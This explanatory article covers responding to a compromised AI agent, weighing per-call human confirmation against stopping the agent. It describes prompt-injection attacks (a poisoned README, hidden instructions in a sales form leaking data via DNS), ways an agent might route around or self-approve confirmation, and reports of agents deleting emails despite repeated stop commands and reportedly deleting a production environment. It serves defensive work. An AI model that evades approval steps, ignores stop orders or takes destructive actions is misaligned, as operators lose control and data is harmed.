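# Human confirmation of every tool call as a response to a compromised AI agent

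## Compromised agents, tool calls and the choices open to a responder

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It might search a database, read the results, then draft and send an email. An attacker who gains influence over the agent can use those tools too. The operator then has to decide what to do with the agent while people investigate. One option is per-call confirmation, which keeps the agent working but requires a person to approve each tool call before it runs.

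Few organisations have settled this question in advance. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Deloitte showing that 74% of organisations expect to make at least moderate use of AI agents by 2027, while 21% say they have a mature model for governing them. According to the paper, most security teams have written procedures for ransomware and hijacked email accounts, but very few have one for discovering that an attacker has been steering a production assistant for three weeks.

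### How an agent acts

A language model produces text, and a separate program, usually written by the operator, acts on it. *How tool use works*, the AI company Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model and the program interact in a loop.

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools, with a description of the inputs each one takes.
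2. The model replies with one or more tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that gives the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The application reads the arguments and runs the operation, which could be a database query, a web request or a file write.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the results added.
5. The model proposes further calls, and the loop repeats, or it gives a final answer and the loop ends.

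A model's context is the text it is given at each turn. Every tool call's result goes into the context, and the model uses the context to choose its next call.

Between steps 2 and 3, the model has proposed a call but nothing has happened yet, so ordinary code can let the call through, refuse it or hold it for a person. However, Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and those calls have usually finished by the time the operator's application is notified of them. An operator who wanted to hold every call would have to switch such tools off or replace them with versions that run locally.

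Tool calls also differ in whether they have side effects, which are changes that a call makes outside the agent, such as a sent email or a deleted record. A search has no side effects, but its results enter the agent's context and can influence the next call.

### Routes to compromise

An agent is compromised when an attacker's instructions, code or credentials steer what it does. The best-known route is prompt injection, in which the agent reads instructions hidden in other material and follows them as if they came from its operator. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes a coding assistant that can browse the web and run system commands. A user asks it to find a popular Python project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README file telling the AI to download and run a program. The line enters the assistant's context with the rest of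 the file, and the assistant may well follow it.

Developers have tried to mark some text as instructions and the rest as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes these efforts as an overlay on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two." The agency prefers to think of the model as a confusable deputy, a component that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. SQL injection, an older attack, inserts commands into database queries, and programmers know how to prevent it. Prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in that way, the agency's researchers wrote in December 2025, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*.

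Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports an attack of this kind on Agentforce, a widely sold Salesforce product. Researchers at the security firm Zenity Labs put hidden instructions into a public sales-enquiry form that feeds into a company's customer database. When an Agentforce agent later processed the new record as part of its normal work, it followed the hidden instructions. The agent could then query account data, including company names and deal sizes, and leak it past Salesforce's filter on outbound links by using DNS, the internet's address system. Nobody at the target company had to click anything. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce completed the fix on August 18. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are also building tools for this kind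 of attack.

A malicious plugin or dependency brings the attacker's code into the system, whereas prompt injection brings in only text. Dehghantanha gives the hypothetical example of a "Calculator" plugin that waits for certain prompts and then acts with the agent's privileges. Legitimate code with vulnerabilities can be nearly as useful to an attacker. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 flaws allowing remote code execution across 11 agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents.

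An attacker can fake a user's click by attacking the software around an agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant waited for a user's click before it ran any of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Any other browser extension could forge one with six lines of code and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The forged click started a task rather than approving one, but an approval button that accepted any click would have the same flaw.

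Stolen credentials are a third route. Agents commonly hold tokens that give access to mail, payment and cloud services, and a thief with a token can often call the service directly without involving the agent. Sometimes the agent itself leaks the token. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes abuse of identity and privilege in its top ten risks for agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises that entry as agents that "unintentionally reuse, escalate, or leak" access they have inherited.

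An attacker can also poison an agent's memory. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and an instruction planted in those notes can remain there until the agent recalls it. By then, the web page or email that carried it may be long gone.

The route matters because it determines how much of the system the operator can still rely on. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for the parts whose failure undermines everything else. Dehghantanha's list for agents includes the model's weights, the operator's standing instructions, the software that executes and restricts tool calls, the store of secrets, and the pipeline that indexes the company's own documents. It excludes user input, outside content and tool outputs.

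A prompt injection in a web page starts outside the program that runs the agent's tool calls. The operator can no longer trust what the model proposes, but still controls that program, which will hold every call for confirmation if configured to do so. A malicious plugin may sit inside the program, where it could act without a proposal from the model or change what a reviewer sees on the screen. An attacker can use a stolen token from their own computer, where rules about what the agent may do don't apply. Poisoned memory is an intermediate case because the program may be sound, but restarting it brings back the attacker's instruction.

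Responders will often have to choose a response before they know how the agent was compromised, and an attack may use more than one route. Dehghantanha notes that real incidents rarely depend on a single flaw and that attackers use one tool to prepare an attack through another. An attack on an agent that can run system commands might start with a prompt injection and end by altering the software around the agent.

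### Incident response and the choice of containment

Security teams detect a break-in, contain it, remove its cause and then recover. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines containment as preventing the expansion of an incident. Removing the cause, which it calls eradication, includes deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and fixing the weakness that let the attacker in. During recovery, staff restore the systems to normal operation and confirm that they work.

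Even detecting a compromised agent can be difficult, because nothing may look broken. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that when an attacker talks a customer-facing chatbot into revealing another user's data, the network records it as a successful request. Recovery is also more complicated. A change to the model or its standing instructions can alter behaviour in places that seem unrelated, so they want the team to rerun a full set of tests before the agent is put back into service.

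Responders have the most options during containment. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), lists measures that include disabling tools, rolling back to an earlier model, isolating systems and temporarily putting a human in the loop. Dehghantanha's options range from pausing the agent's tools, or having it only simulate its actions, to revoking its credentials and cutting off its network access. Meghnagi and colleagues write that shutting down a customer-facing assistant completely "may be the safest choice but also costly", and they recommend that operators prepare graduated steps for each system.

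NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave the classic criteria for choosing among containment measures in August 2012, in revision 2 of its incident handling guide, SP 800-61. There are six of them, and each carries over to agents:

- Potential damage to resources, and theft of them. For an agent this extends to everything its tools and tokens can reach.
- The need to preserve evidence.
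- Service availability, meaning here the customers or staff who depend on the agent.
- The time and resources the measure takes to carry out.
- Effectiveness, which NIST divides into partial and full containment.
- Duration. NIST's examples are an emergency workaround that lasts four hours, a temporary one that lasts two weeks, and a permanent solution.

Evidence deserves more weight with agents than it might get elsewhere, because investigators can't count on reproducing an attack. Meghnagi and colleagues note that the same malicious prompt can succeed in one session and fail in the next. Investigators therefore depend on the trace, which is the linked, time-ordered record of one agent run, and on the state of the system when they reach it. CoSAI accordingly advises responders to make forensic copies before they contain anything.

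NIST's 2012 guide also warned against both hasty and delayed containment. An organisation that knows of a compromise and lets it continue may be liable if the attacker goes on to attack others. The guide accepted monitoring an attacker only by diverting them into a sandbox, an isolated environment, after taking legal advice. But containment can also cause damage. The guide describes a malicious process that checks its network connection at intervals and overwrites or encrypts the disk when a responder disconnects the machine from the network.

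Revision 3 (Nelson and colleagues, 2025) replaced that guide. It keeps duration as a consideration and adds a broader set of risk factors, including how critical the asset is, how the incident has affected data and operations, and how recoverable the damage is. It also tells responders to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. Nelson and colleagues explain that in 2012 most incidents were over within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months. Any measure that needs continuous human attention would be hard to sustain for that long.

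### A support agent reads a bad ticket

Suppose a retailer runs a customer-support agent that answers tickets, looks up orders, writes to customers and keeps notes for later sessions. The operator has learned from an alert that something is steering the agent, but doesn't know what it is or when it started. The next ticket in the queue is a complaint about a late parcel. Text below the complaint, which a person viewing the page would not notice, instructs the agent to collect customer records, send them to an address outside the company and remember to do the same again. During this run, the agent proposes five tool calls.

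| Tool call | What happens if it runs | Why a support agent might make such a call anyway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| read_ticket | The complaint and the hidden instructions enter the context | It opens every ticket this way |
| search_customers | Customer records enter the context | It has to find the customer who wrote in |
| export_records | The records go into a file | Customers sometimes ask for a copy of their own data |
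| send_email | The file goes to the outside address | Nearly all its replies go to outside addresses |
| write_memory | A note tells later sessions to repeat the theft | It keeps notes on recurring problems |

The hidden instructions have not influenced the agent when it proposes the first call, because they have no effect on this run until read_ticket brings them in. The email is the call that can't be undone. The memory note changes nothing outside the agent, so strictly it has no side effect, but it could last longer than anything else in the run. The example also makes the defender's job fairly easy, because the stolen data leaves through a tool with a plain name and a visible recipient, whereas the Agentforce attack relied on the agent's ability to display links or images to a user.

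The operator can respond in three ways. It can stop the agent first, shutting it down and revoking its credentials before investigating further. It can keep the agent running under per-call confirmation, where a person approves or refuses each of the five calls before it runs. Or it can use selective approval, where only the calls the operator classes as risky need a person's approval and the rest run automatically.

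## The case for confirming every call

Selective approval would require the retailer to decide which of its support agent's tools are dangerous before anyone knows which ones the attacker is using. The main argument for per-call confirmation is that it doesn't require this decision. That argument applies to the first hours or days of an incident, not to the everyday running of agents.

### Why a list of risky calls is a guess

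Even vendors, who can decide before an incident, disagree on which actions should need human approval. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, suggests letting agents read data freely and counts external communications among the higher-risk operations that need stricter approval. Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes the Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs cloud systems. In its review mode, a person must approve changes to Azure infrastructure, such as restarting an application, but the agent can send emails, post to Teams and query outside data sources without approval. Those rules suit an agent whose most likely accident is breaking a production system, but during a data theft they would let the agent email data out without approval.

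Most people would list export_records and send_email as the support agent's tools that need confirmation. Confirming only those calls would stop the theft in the example, but the agent could still make unconfirmed calls to write_memory, which carries the attacker's instruction into later sessions, and to search_customers, which can load far more records than one complaint requires.

An agent may also try another approach after a user rejects its call, as GitLab's *Agent tool governance* documentation notes. If a reviewer refuses the export, a hijacked support agent could paste the records into a ticket comment, using a tool that nobody thought to list as needing approval. When every call needs approval, the reviewer sees the second attempt too.

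AWS warns against relying on a language model to classify requests if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent, because hostile text could cause it to rate a request as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules instead. Hostile text can't change these rules, but somebody has to write them beforehand with particular attacks in mind. Confirming every call removes the need for a classifier, but it leaves reviewers to judge every call, and their accuracy is a separate problem.

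The measure is also easy to reverse. If the alert turns out to be false, the operator changes a setting back and doesn't have to reissue credentials or rebuild a deleted session. The retailer's customers still get answers, although more slowly. The agent's context and memory stay in place for investigators, and each refused call adds a record of something the attacker wanted. CoSAI asks responders to contain an incident without destroying evidence and to consider the effect on the business. Per-call confirmation is one of the few measures that can meet both requests reasonably well.

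### How one call is held

Suppose the reviewer has approved read_ticket and search_customers, and the agent now proposes export_records.

1. **Proposal.** The model proposes the call, with arguments that ask for every customer's record. Nothing has run.
2. **Hold.** The program that runs the agent's tools stops and sends the request to an approval service. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a research system in which the agent pauses completely at this point. It runs no other tools and makes no further requests to the model. The software checks for a decision every two seconds, for up to five minutes.
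3. **Display.** The reviewer sees the tool's name and the exact arguments. A card that read only "export customer records" would look like routine work. What gives the attack away is an argument requesting everyone's records on a ticket about one late parcel. AWS also wants reviewers to have the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences.
4. **Decision.** The reviewer approves or refuses the call.
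5. **Execution or refusal.** After an approval, the program runs the call it stored at step 2. After a refusal, it sends the model a result stating that the reviewer denied the call. The loop then continues, and the program holds whatever the model proposes next.
6. **Log entry.** AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision and any escalation to another reviewer.

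Aegis makes the log harder to alter by linking its entries with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program computes from data. Each entry's hash covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(n) = SHA-256(data(n) ‖ h(n−1))

Here SHA-256 is a standard hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data. If someone edits an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one that the next entry depends on, and an offline check detects the mismatch. Aegis also signs each entry with the agent's key. An attacker who held that key and controlled the stored log could recompute the whole chain, so investigators need a copy of the log stored elsewhere.

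### What the approval step depends on

The program, rather than the model, must enforce the hold, because an agent that has only been told to ask first may stop asking. Summer Yue, director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research" at Meta (Fortune, 2026), found this in February 2026 while using OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent that people run on their own computers. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue had told the agent to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to.

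This had worked on a small test inbox. The real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for more. The instruction was lost, and the agent began deleting emails. Screenshots show Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" a minute after that, while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the computer. International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue telling the agent afterwards that it stopped only when "I killed all the processes on the host."

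No attacker was involved. The original instruction and the later pleas were all text for a model to interpret, and a hijacked agent would be even less likely to obey such text. OpenClaw does have an enforced approval setting, but according to its security guidance, the agent by default runs commands on the host computer without approval prompts. The screenshots show the agent deleting mail through such commands, so the enforced setting, as the project now documents it, would have held each one for approval.

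Approval must also apply to the exact request that the reviewer saw. Otherwise an attacker could show the reviewer a harmless request and change it before it runs. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes in detail how to prevent this. The software ties each approval to the command, its arguments and the folder it will run in. For commands on paired machines, it prepares a plan before asking the reviewer and later runs that stored plan, discarding any edits made in between. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw tries to identify the script file and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval. If it can't identify exactly one such file, it refuses the command. *Exec approvals* describes this file check as best-effort, because programs can load other code in ways the check doesn't cover. For export_records, the program only needs to keep the filter and destination that the reviewer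 approved and run the export with those values.

If nobody answers a confirmation request, the program should refuse the call. OpenClaw does this by default when a prompt times out or no reviewer is connected, but an operator can set the fallback to allow the call instead, so a responder should check that setting. AWS also treats blocking as the usual safe outcome of a timeout. GitLab gives the agent no tools if the software can't work out which rules apply. But a GitLab tool that has no rule runs without asking, which could surprise an operator who believed that every tool was covered.

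Who approves matters more during a compromise than in ordinary use. GitLab shows the approval card to the person using the agent. With a customer-facing agent, that person might have sent the malicious ticket. Even an innocent user won't know what the investigators are looking for. The Azure agent accepts approvals only from its administrators. A responder needs a separate approval workflow for designated reviewers, which AWS distinguishes from confirmation built into an application, suited to cases where the user is also the approver.

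Finally, the hold has to cover work that nobody is watching. Many agents run on a schedule, and some start sub-agents. A new Azure SRE Agent starts in review mode, but its scheduled tasks and incident response plans each have their own setting, which defaults to autonomous. Changing the agent's general mode would therefore leave them running without review.

OpenClaw sends approval requests from scheduled jobs on its main machine to connected approval apps, and refuses them immediately if none is connected. On other paired machines, scheduled jobs show no approval requests and follow the existing policy. Choosing "Always allow" for a scheduled job also creates a standing grant, which lets that job repeat the same operation without asking. During an incident, somebody should list and revoke those grants. Sub-agents need a similar check, because OpenClaw keeps a separate list of permitted commands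 for each agent.

### Controls that operators already have

Several products can hold a tool call for a person to approve or reject, but none has a single control specifically for a compromised agent. They differ in which calls they can hold and how quickly a responder could make them hold every call.

| Control | Calls it can hold | Who approves | How to switch it during an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
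| GitLab tool governance | Any tool set to Always Ask | The person using the agent | The owner of the top-level group sets each tool, for all projects without their own rule |
| OpenClaw command approvals | Commands on a host computer | Operators with a connected app | An operator changes the policy on each host, locally or remotely |
| Azure SRE Agent review mode (Microsoft) | Changes to Azure infrastructure | The agent's administrators | Someone edits each response plan and scheduled task |
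| AWS approval patterns | Whatever the operator has routed through them | The application's user or separate reviewers | Depends on what the operator has built |
| Aegis (Yuan and colleagues) | Calls through its own client that it rates high-risk or critical | A reviewer at a dashboard | The operator would have to change the rules on its gateway |

GitLab's system, which is still in beta, comes close to a central switch. Each tool can be set to Always Allow, which runs it silently, Always Ask, which pauses for approval, or Always Deny, which hides it from the agent. By default, tools that read data run freely and tools that write or delete require approval, so an owner who wanted to confirm every call would have to change each reading tool to Always Ask. A project can set its own rule only if it is at least as strict as the group's. GitLab says the approval card shows the tool's name and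 a description of the action, but doesn't mention whether it shows the full arguments. If it doesn't, a person reviewing a call like export_records could miss the attack.

Azure's review mode is poorly suited to confirming every call because it was designed around infrastructure changes. According to Microsoft's account of how permissions and run modes interact, an agent in review mode carries out any read-only action it already has permission for. A separate feature, described in Microsoft's *Tool access policies*, would work better. It lets an administrator set allow, ask or deny rules for all custom agents and conversations on one SRE Agent. These rules override the run mode where they match, so a global "ask" rule could require confirmation for the emails and outside queries that review mode doesn't cover. Any user can add an allow rule for a single conversation, so a responder would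 want to check that no such exception weakens the global rule.

OpenClaw's "ask: always" setting prompts on every host command, even those someone previously marked "Always allow". OpenClaw checks the policy again immediately before launching a command, so the command doesn't run if a responder withdraws permission while the prompt is open. However, the setting covers only commands on host computers, not every tool an agent might have, and a session with full permissions can skip the approval check. If an operator tries to tighten the policy while a scheduled command is starting, OpenClaw may also refuse the change, and the operator then has to try again.

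AWS supplies components that operators must assemble into an approval system. In its Step Functions service, a workflow can pause and issue a token. A separate application shows the request to a reviewer and uses the token to report success or failure, so the reviewer never needs direct access to the workflow. Its Bedrock Agents service can ask the application's user to confirm a particular function, or it can return all proposed calls in a group of actions to the application, which decides what to do with them. An operator who had already set up the second option for every group could start requiring approval during an incident by changing its own application. Otherwise, the operator would have to rebuild the agent during the incident.

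Aegis is the only one of these controls with published test results. It sits between the agent and its tools, and works with 14 agent frameworks. It extracts all the text from a call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and checks the call against the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, it blocked all 48 attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries that contained the word OR in a position typical of an attack. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds.

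These results show that software can intercept every call while adding almost no computing time, but they provide little evidence about human confirmation. The 8.3 milliseconds excludes any wait for a person, and the test did not measure whether reviewers made good decisions. The researchers also chose the 48 attacks from known techniques, and they acknowledge that their rules may miss new ones. For example, one rule for detecting stolen data looks for more than five kilobytes going to an outside address, which an attacker could avoid by sending less at a time. Aegis is designed for selective approval, in which a reviewer sees only the calls it rates as dangerous, but an operator could keep its interception and log and send every call to a reviewer.

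### Who recommends it, and who has done it

The published advice supports temporary human approval but does not go as far as confirming every call. CoSAI lists a human in the loop as a temporary guardrail, but its specific advice for agents is to disable tools, strengthen authorisation and check that the agent has only the privileges it needs. Its sample procedure for prompt injection is stricter. Responders suspend the session and have a person review its history if the malicious instructions came from a user, and they take the agent offline if the instructions came from its own configuration.

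The *Agent Incident Response Playbook* from Infosys, an IT services company, comes closest to endorsing the idea of confirming every call. It recommends building two emergency controls before an agent goes into service: a kill switch, which stops all the agent's actions, and a "safe mode", in which the agent can analyse a problem and recommend an action but can't carry it out. For example, an agent that normally restarts failed services would diagnose the failure and propose a restart, which a person would have to authorise. If an agent has begun approving the wrong invoices, Infosys would put it into safe mode and require human approval for all invoice actions until the team has fixed the fault.

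Safe mode is broader than selective approval because it holds every action, risky or not. It is narrower than per-call confirmation because an agent has to read data to analyse anything, and Infosys does not suggest that a person approve each read. The playbook also includes a scenario much like the retailer's, in which a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore policy and disclose account details. In that case, Infosys would stop the agent from sending messages and let it write only drafts. Having a reviewer confirm each email might achieve the same result, but Infosys chose not to depend on a reviewer.

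*Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems*, an independent guide, is even more selective. Its quick containment measures include requiring approval for a high-risk action, disabling one capability and pausing writes to memory. But it shares one point with the case for confirming everything, that teams need to design such measures in advance. Otherwise, the guide says, the response becomes an argument about who has the authority to shut something down.

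There appears to be no public account of an organisation handling a live compromise by confirming every call. Infosys's scenarios are illustrations, and the other guides give procedures without reporting how they worked in a real attack. Some organisations may have tried it, since companies often keep the details of incidents private. But without recorded results, the case rests on reasoning about how the mechanism works.

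The closest precedent, though only a loose one, is an AWS outage in December 2025. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four unnamed sources, about a 13-hour interruption involving Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. One source said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. HiddenLayer, a security company, adds that the engineers reportedly skipped the peer approval normally required for a human's changes, and that the agent decided to delete and recreate the environment.

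Amazon rejected this account. It blamed a misconfigured role, meaning the engineer's account had the wrong permissions, and said the event affected one service in one region. According to The Decoder (2026), the company called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved. Amazon confirmed that it had since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that the company had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

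The Kiro outage is more useful as a warning about defaults than as support for confirming a compromised agent's every call. Nobody had hijacked Kiro, and peer review for access to production systems is a permanent preventive rule that may involve one approval for a whole series of actions. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise, yet the outage still happened. A responder relying on confirmation has to check that it is switched on for the agent and that the agent's permissions don't let it bypass confirmation.

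A later story about Amazon is easy to confuse with this one. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) covers reports from March 2026 that Amazon's retail division would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

### Attacks that confirmation does not touch

Per-call confirmation controls only the path from the model's proposal to the tool. If an attacker uses a stolen token elsewhere, no request will appear in the reviewer's queue. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the client it monitors. If anyone suspects that credentials have leaked, the operator has to replace them, whatever it decides to do with the agent. The agent can then continue under confirmation with the new credentials, provided the attacker can't reach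 those too.

A compromised host is worse because the attacker may control the approval step. OpenClaw's security guidance assumes that the host and its configuration are trustworthy, and treats anyone who can modify them as a trusted operator. An attacker with that access could turn approvals off. The guidance describes approvals as guardrails, and recommends sandboxing and separate machines where an operator needs a strong boundary.

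An agent that can operate a screen might approve its own requests. On Macs, OpenClaw keeps its approval panels out of one kind of screenshot and blocks the agent's built-in control of the mouse and keyboard while an approval is pending. These protections don't cover browser automation or third-party automation tools on the same machine. OpenClaw therefore advises against combining command approvals with unrestricted computer use when the operator doesn't trust the model. That advice applies to any agent under investigation. Reviewers would be safer working from a separate device, through an account the agent can't reach.

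Data can also leave without a tool call. A support agent's reply to a customer in a chat window is ordinary text that the application displays. A hijacked agent could put another customer's address in that reply, or include a link that leaks data when the customer's browser loads it. To prevent this, the operator would have to hold the agent's replies for approval as well as its tool calls.

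## The case for stopping the agent first

An agent that isn't running can't leak data in a chat reply or approve its own requests. Stopping it closes several gaps that confirmation leaves open, and some published guides to handling a serious compromise make it the first step.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* is for people who suspect that their gateway (the program that hosts their agent) or a linked chat account has been compromised. The first instruction is to stop the gateway. The operator then limits it to connections from the same machine, restricts risky direct messages and group chats, and removes any rule that lets everyone in. Next, the operator replaces the gateway's own password or token, the secrets on other machines that can call it, and the credentials for outside services. The operator reads the logs and collects evidence last.

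Dehghantanha suggests human approval or simulated actions for an agent that behaves oddly. If responders suspect a compromise, such as leaked data or an unauthorised action, Dehghantanha suggests isolating the agent. This means revoking its credentials, blocking its outbound traffic, freezing its queues of pending work and taking a snapshot of its sandboxes.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers a harder case, in which something planted in the system lies dormant until triggered. It recommends similar first steps, plus making shared storage read-only. These steps work even if nobody knows what the trigger is or where the implant sits. Per-call confirmation doesn't require that knowledge either, but it relies on a reviewer to recognise a harmful call.

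### Why holding every call may not be enough

A reviewer who makes one mistake may not be able to undo it. If the retailer's reviewer approves the email with the customer file attached, the data is gone. The risk also grows with the number of harmful calls the agent proposes. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of them, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the agent proposes 20 during the investigation. If the reviewer's chance of error is the same each time and independent of the other calls, the probability of approving at least one is

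1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Real reviewers would probably become more suspicious after the first few malicious calls, and the operator could stop the agent as soon as one call was clearly hostile. But each step of an attack can look ordinary, so there may be no obvious first warning.

A compromised host may not enforce the approval step. MITRE (2026), a US nonprofit that catalogues attack techniques, noted in an investigation of OpenClaw that an attacker who fully compromises the host can change the agent's configuration. Operators can terminate the agent from outside the host and revoke its credentials with the services that issued them without relying on the host.

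Keeping a compromised system running also carries legal and practical risks. NIST's 2012 guide called delayed containment dangerous because an attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems. Revision 3 softens "is dangerous" to "can be dangerous". It still advises responders to consult their legal department before diverting an attacker into a sandbox for observation, but the passage no longer includes the 2012 sentence about liability or the instruction not to monitor attackers in any other way.

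The legal risk remains despite those omissions. Revision 3 is less detailed by design, because NIST decided that a single static publication could no longer keep up with the details of incident response. Per-call confirmation also differs somewhat from the delay NIST had in mind, since the attacker can't act through the agent's tools without an approval. But if the retailer's reviewer approved the theft, the company would have to explain why it let an agent it knew was compromised send the email.

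### How to stop an agent properly

Killing the process is only one part of a stop, and usually not the first. The order below combines the advice in several guides.

1. **Pause new steps.** The operator stops the program from sending the model another turn or starting another tool call. The agent's context stays in place. A call that is already running may still finish, so someone has to check for its effects.
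2. **Revoke credentials at the issuer.** Deleting a token from the agent's settings leaves any stolen copy valid. The operator has to cancel it with the service that issued it, and block the agent's outbound traffic in the meantime.
3. **Stop child agents, queued jobs and schedules.** Any of these can continue the attacker's work after the main agent has paused.
4. **Take a snapshot.** Responders copy the sandbox, conversation history, memory and logs to a place the agent can't reach.
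5. **Terminate.** The operator ends the remaining processes and makes sure that nothing restarts them.

Nakash, a co-founder of Reco, which sells security software for AI agents, explains in *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (2026) why the second step often goes wrong. An agent may use an access grant that belongs to no particular person, so resetting the password of the employee who installed it may have no effect. Cached sessions and refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new access, can also survive a revocation. Responders therefore have to test that the agent's access has ended. They should also look for other installations. If 40 accounts use the same integration, revoking one grant leaves the other 39 exposed.

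The guides disagree about when to collect evidence. CoSAI wants forensic copies before containment, whereas Nakash would delay revocation to collect evidence only if the delay doesn't materially increase the risk. If the agent is sharing data externally or making privileged changes, containment comes first. Any longer delay should be a documented decision by the incident commander, with a time limit. Pausing the agent eases this conflict, because a paused agent can't take new steps but its state can still be copied. Pausing doesn't stop an attacker who has a stolen token, so revocation comes before the snapshot.

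Operators can practise all of this. Dehghantanha proposes measuring the time to contain:

TTC = t(contain) − t(start)

Here t(start) is when the incident began and t(contain) is when an automatic switch or an operator contained it. The survey recommends running drills with safe incidents, such as an agent stuck in an endless loop, and reporting the slowest results as well as the median. It also advises making the cleanup safe to repeat and never building a stop that depends on the agent finishing a risky action first.

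### Why a killed agent can come back

Killing a process ends the agent's run for good only if nothing else can restart it. Akka, which sells software for building distributed systems, explains in its guide *What happens when an agent fails mid-task?* that if the agent's progress exists only in the process's memory, it is lost when the process dies, and the task starts again from the beginning. If the software writes each completed step to a durable journal, the agent can resume from the last completed step, on a different machine if necessary.

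Developers want agents to resume after a crash so that a long task doesn't fail whenever a server does. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that keeps the session log outside the harness, the program that runs the agent's loop. If a harness crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* documents a similar feature that is on by default and also covers sub-agents. Such software may treat a responder's kill as a crash and resume the agent.

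OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* shows how a restart could undo a stop. When the gateway restarts, even after the operator killed it by force, it sends each eligible interrupted run a message asking the agent to inspect the current state and continue. Queued messages also run, and scheduled jobs follow their own timetable. The operator incident guide calls for a restart after certain credential changes, so an operator who followed it could resume the hijacked run. The gateway checks permissions before resuming a run, but that may not help against prompt injection, because the person who started the run may be a legitimate user.

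OpenClaw has a setting to prevent this. The operator can give the gateway a label, which is recorded with each run. If the operator restarts the gateway with a different label, the gateway abandons interrupted runs and queued messages. Setting a label for the first time has the same effect on runs without one. The operator still has to disable scheduled jobs separately. OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026 described interrupted sub-agents resuming by themselves, but the newer software prompts the parent agent to deal with their unfinished work.

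Child agents are a problem on other platforms too. *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents*, an essay on a personal website, notes that killing the parent process may not stop work it has started elsewhere. The essay recommends a switch that covers the whole session, including sub-agents, retries and linked tasks. Anthropic also warns that an attacker who obtains an agent's tokens can start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Those sessions wouldn't appear in any list of the original agent's children.

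### Stopping one agent without stopping the rest

Operators can stop an agent without shutting down everything else on the same server. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, says most platforms can only shut down the shared runtime, which takes healthy agents offline too. MuleSoft's kill switch can stop a single request, a session, one agent, or all the agents belonging to a customer or business unit. Stopping an agent blocks its traffic to language models through all of MuleSoft's model gateways and makes other agents refuse its requests.

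MuleSoft also offers a restore function, which returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the stop. Operators may be more willing to stop an agent early if they know a false alarm is easy to undo. After a real attack, though, the restored state would include the attacker's instructions.

*Optional Traps* (2026) provides some experimental evidence that a system can stop one agent quickly without stopping others. The researchers had a group of AI agents attack a test system containing canary credentials, which are fake secrets that trigger an alarm when someone uses them. Each agent had its own signed identity, so the system could revoke its access separately. In one test, three agents used canary credentials and lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after receiving them. The system refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access.

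Those times include the wait for each agent to use the bait, after which revocation was immediate. The result is weaker evidence that revocation prevented a theft, because all 90 attempts to export data in that test went to an address that didn't exist and would have failed anyway. *Optional Traps* also warns of false alarms, because harmless automated software may pick up a credential that looks useful. An operator who connected such a trap to an automatic stop would sometimes shut down a healthy agent.

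### What a careless stop destroys

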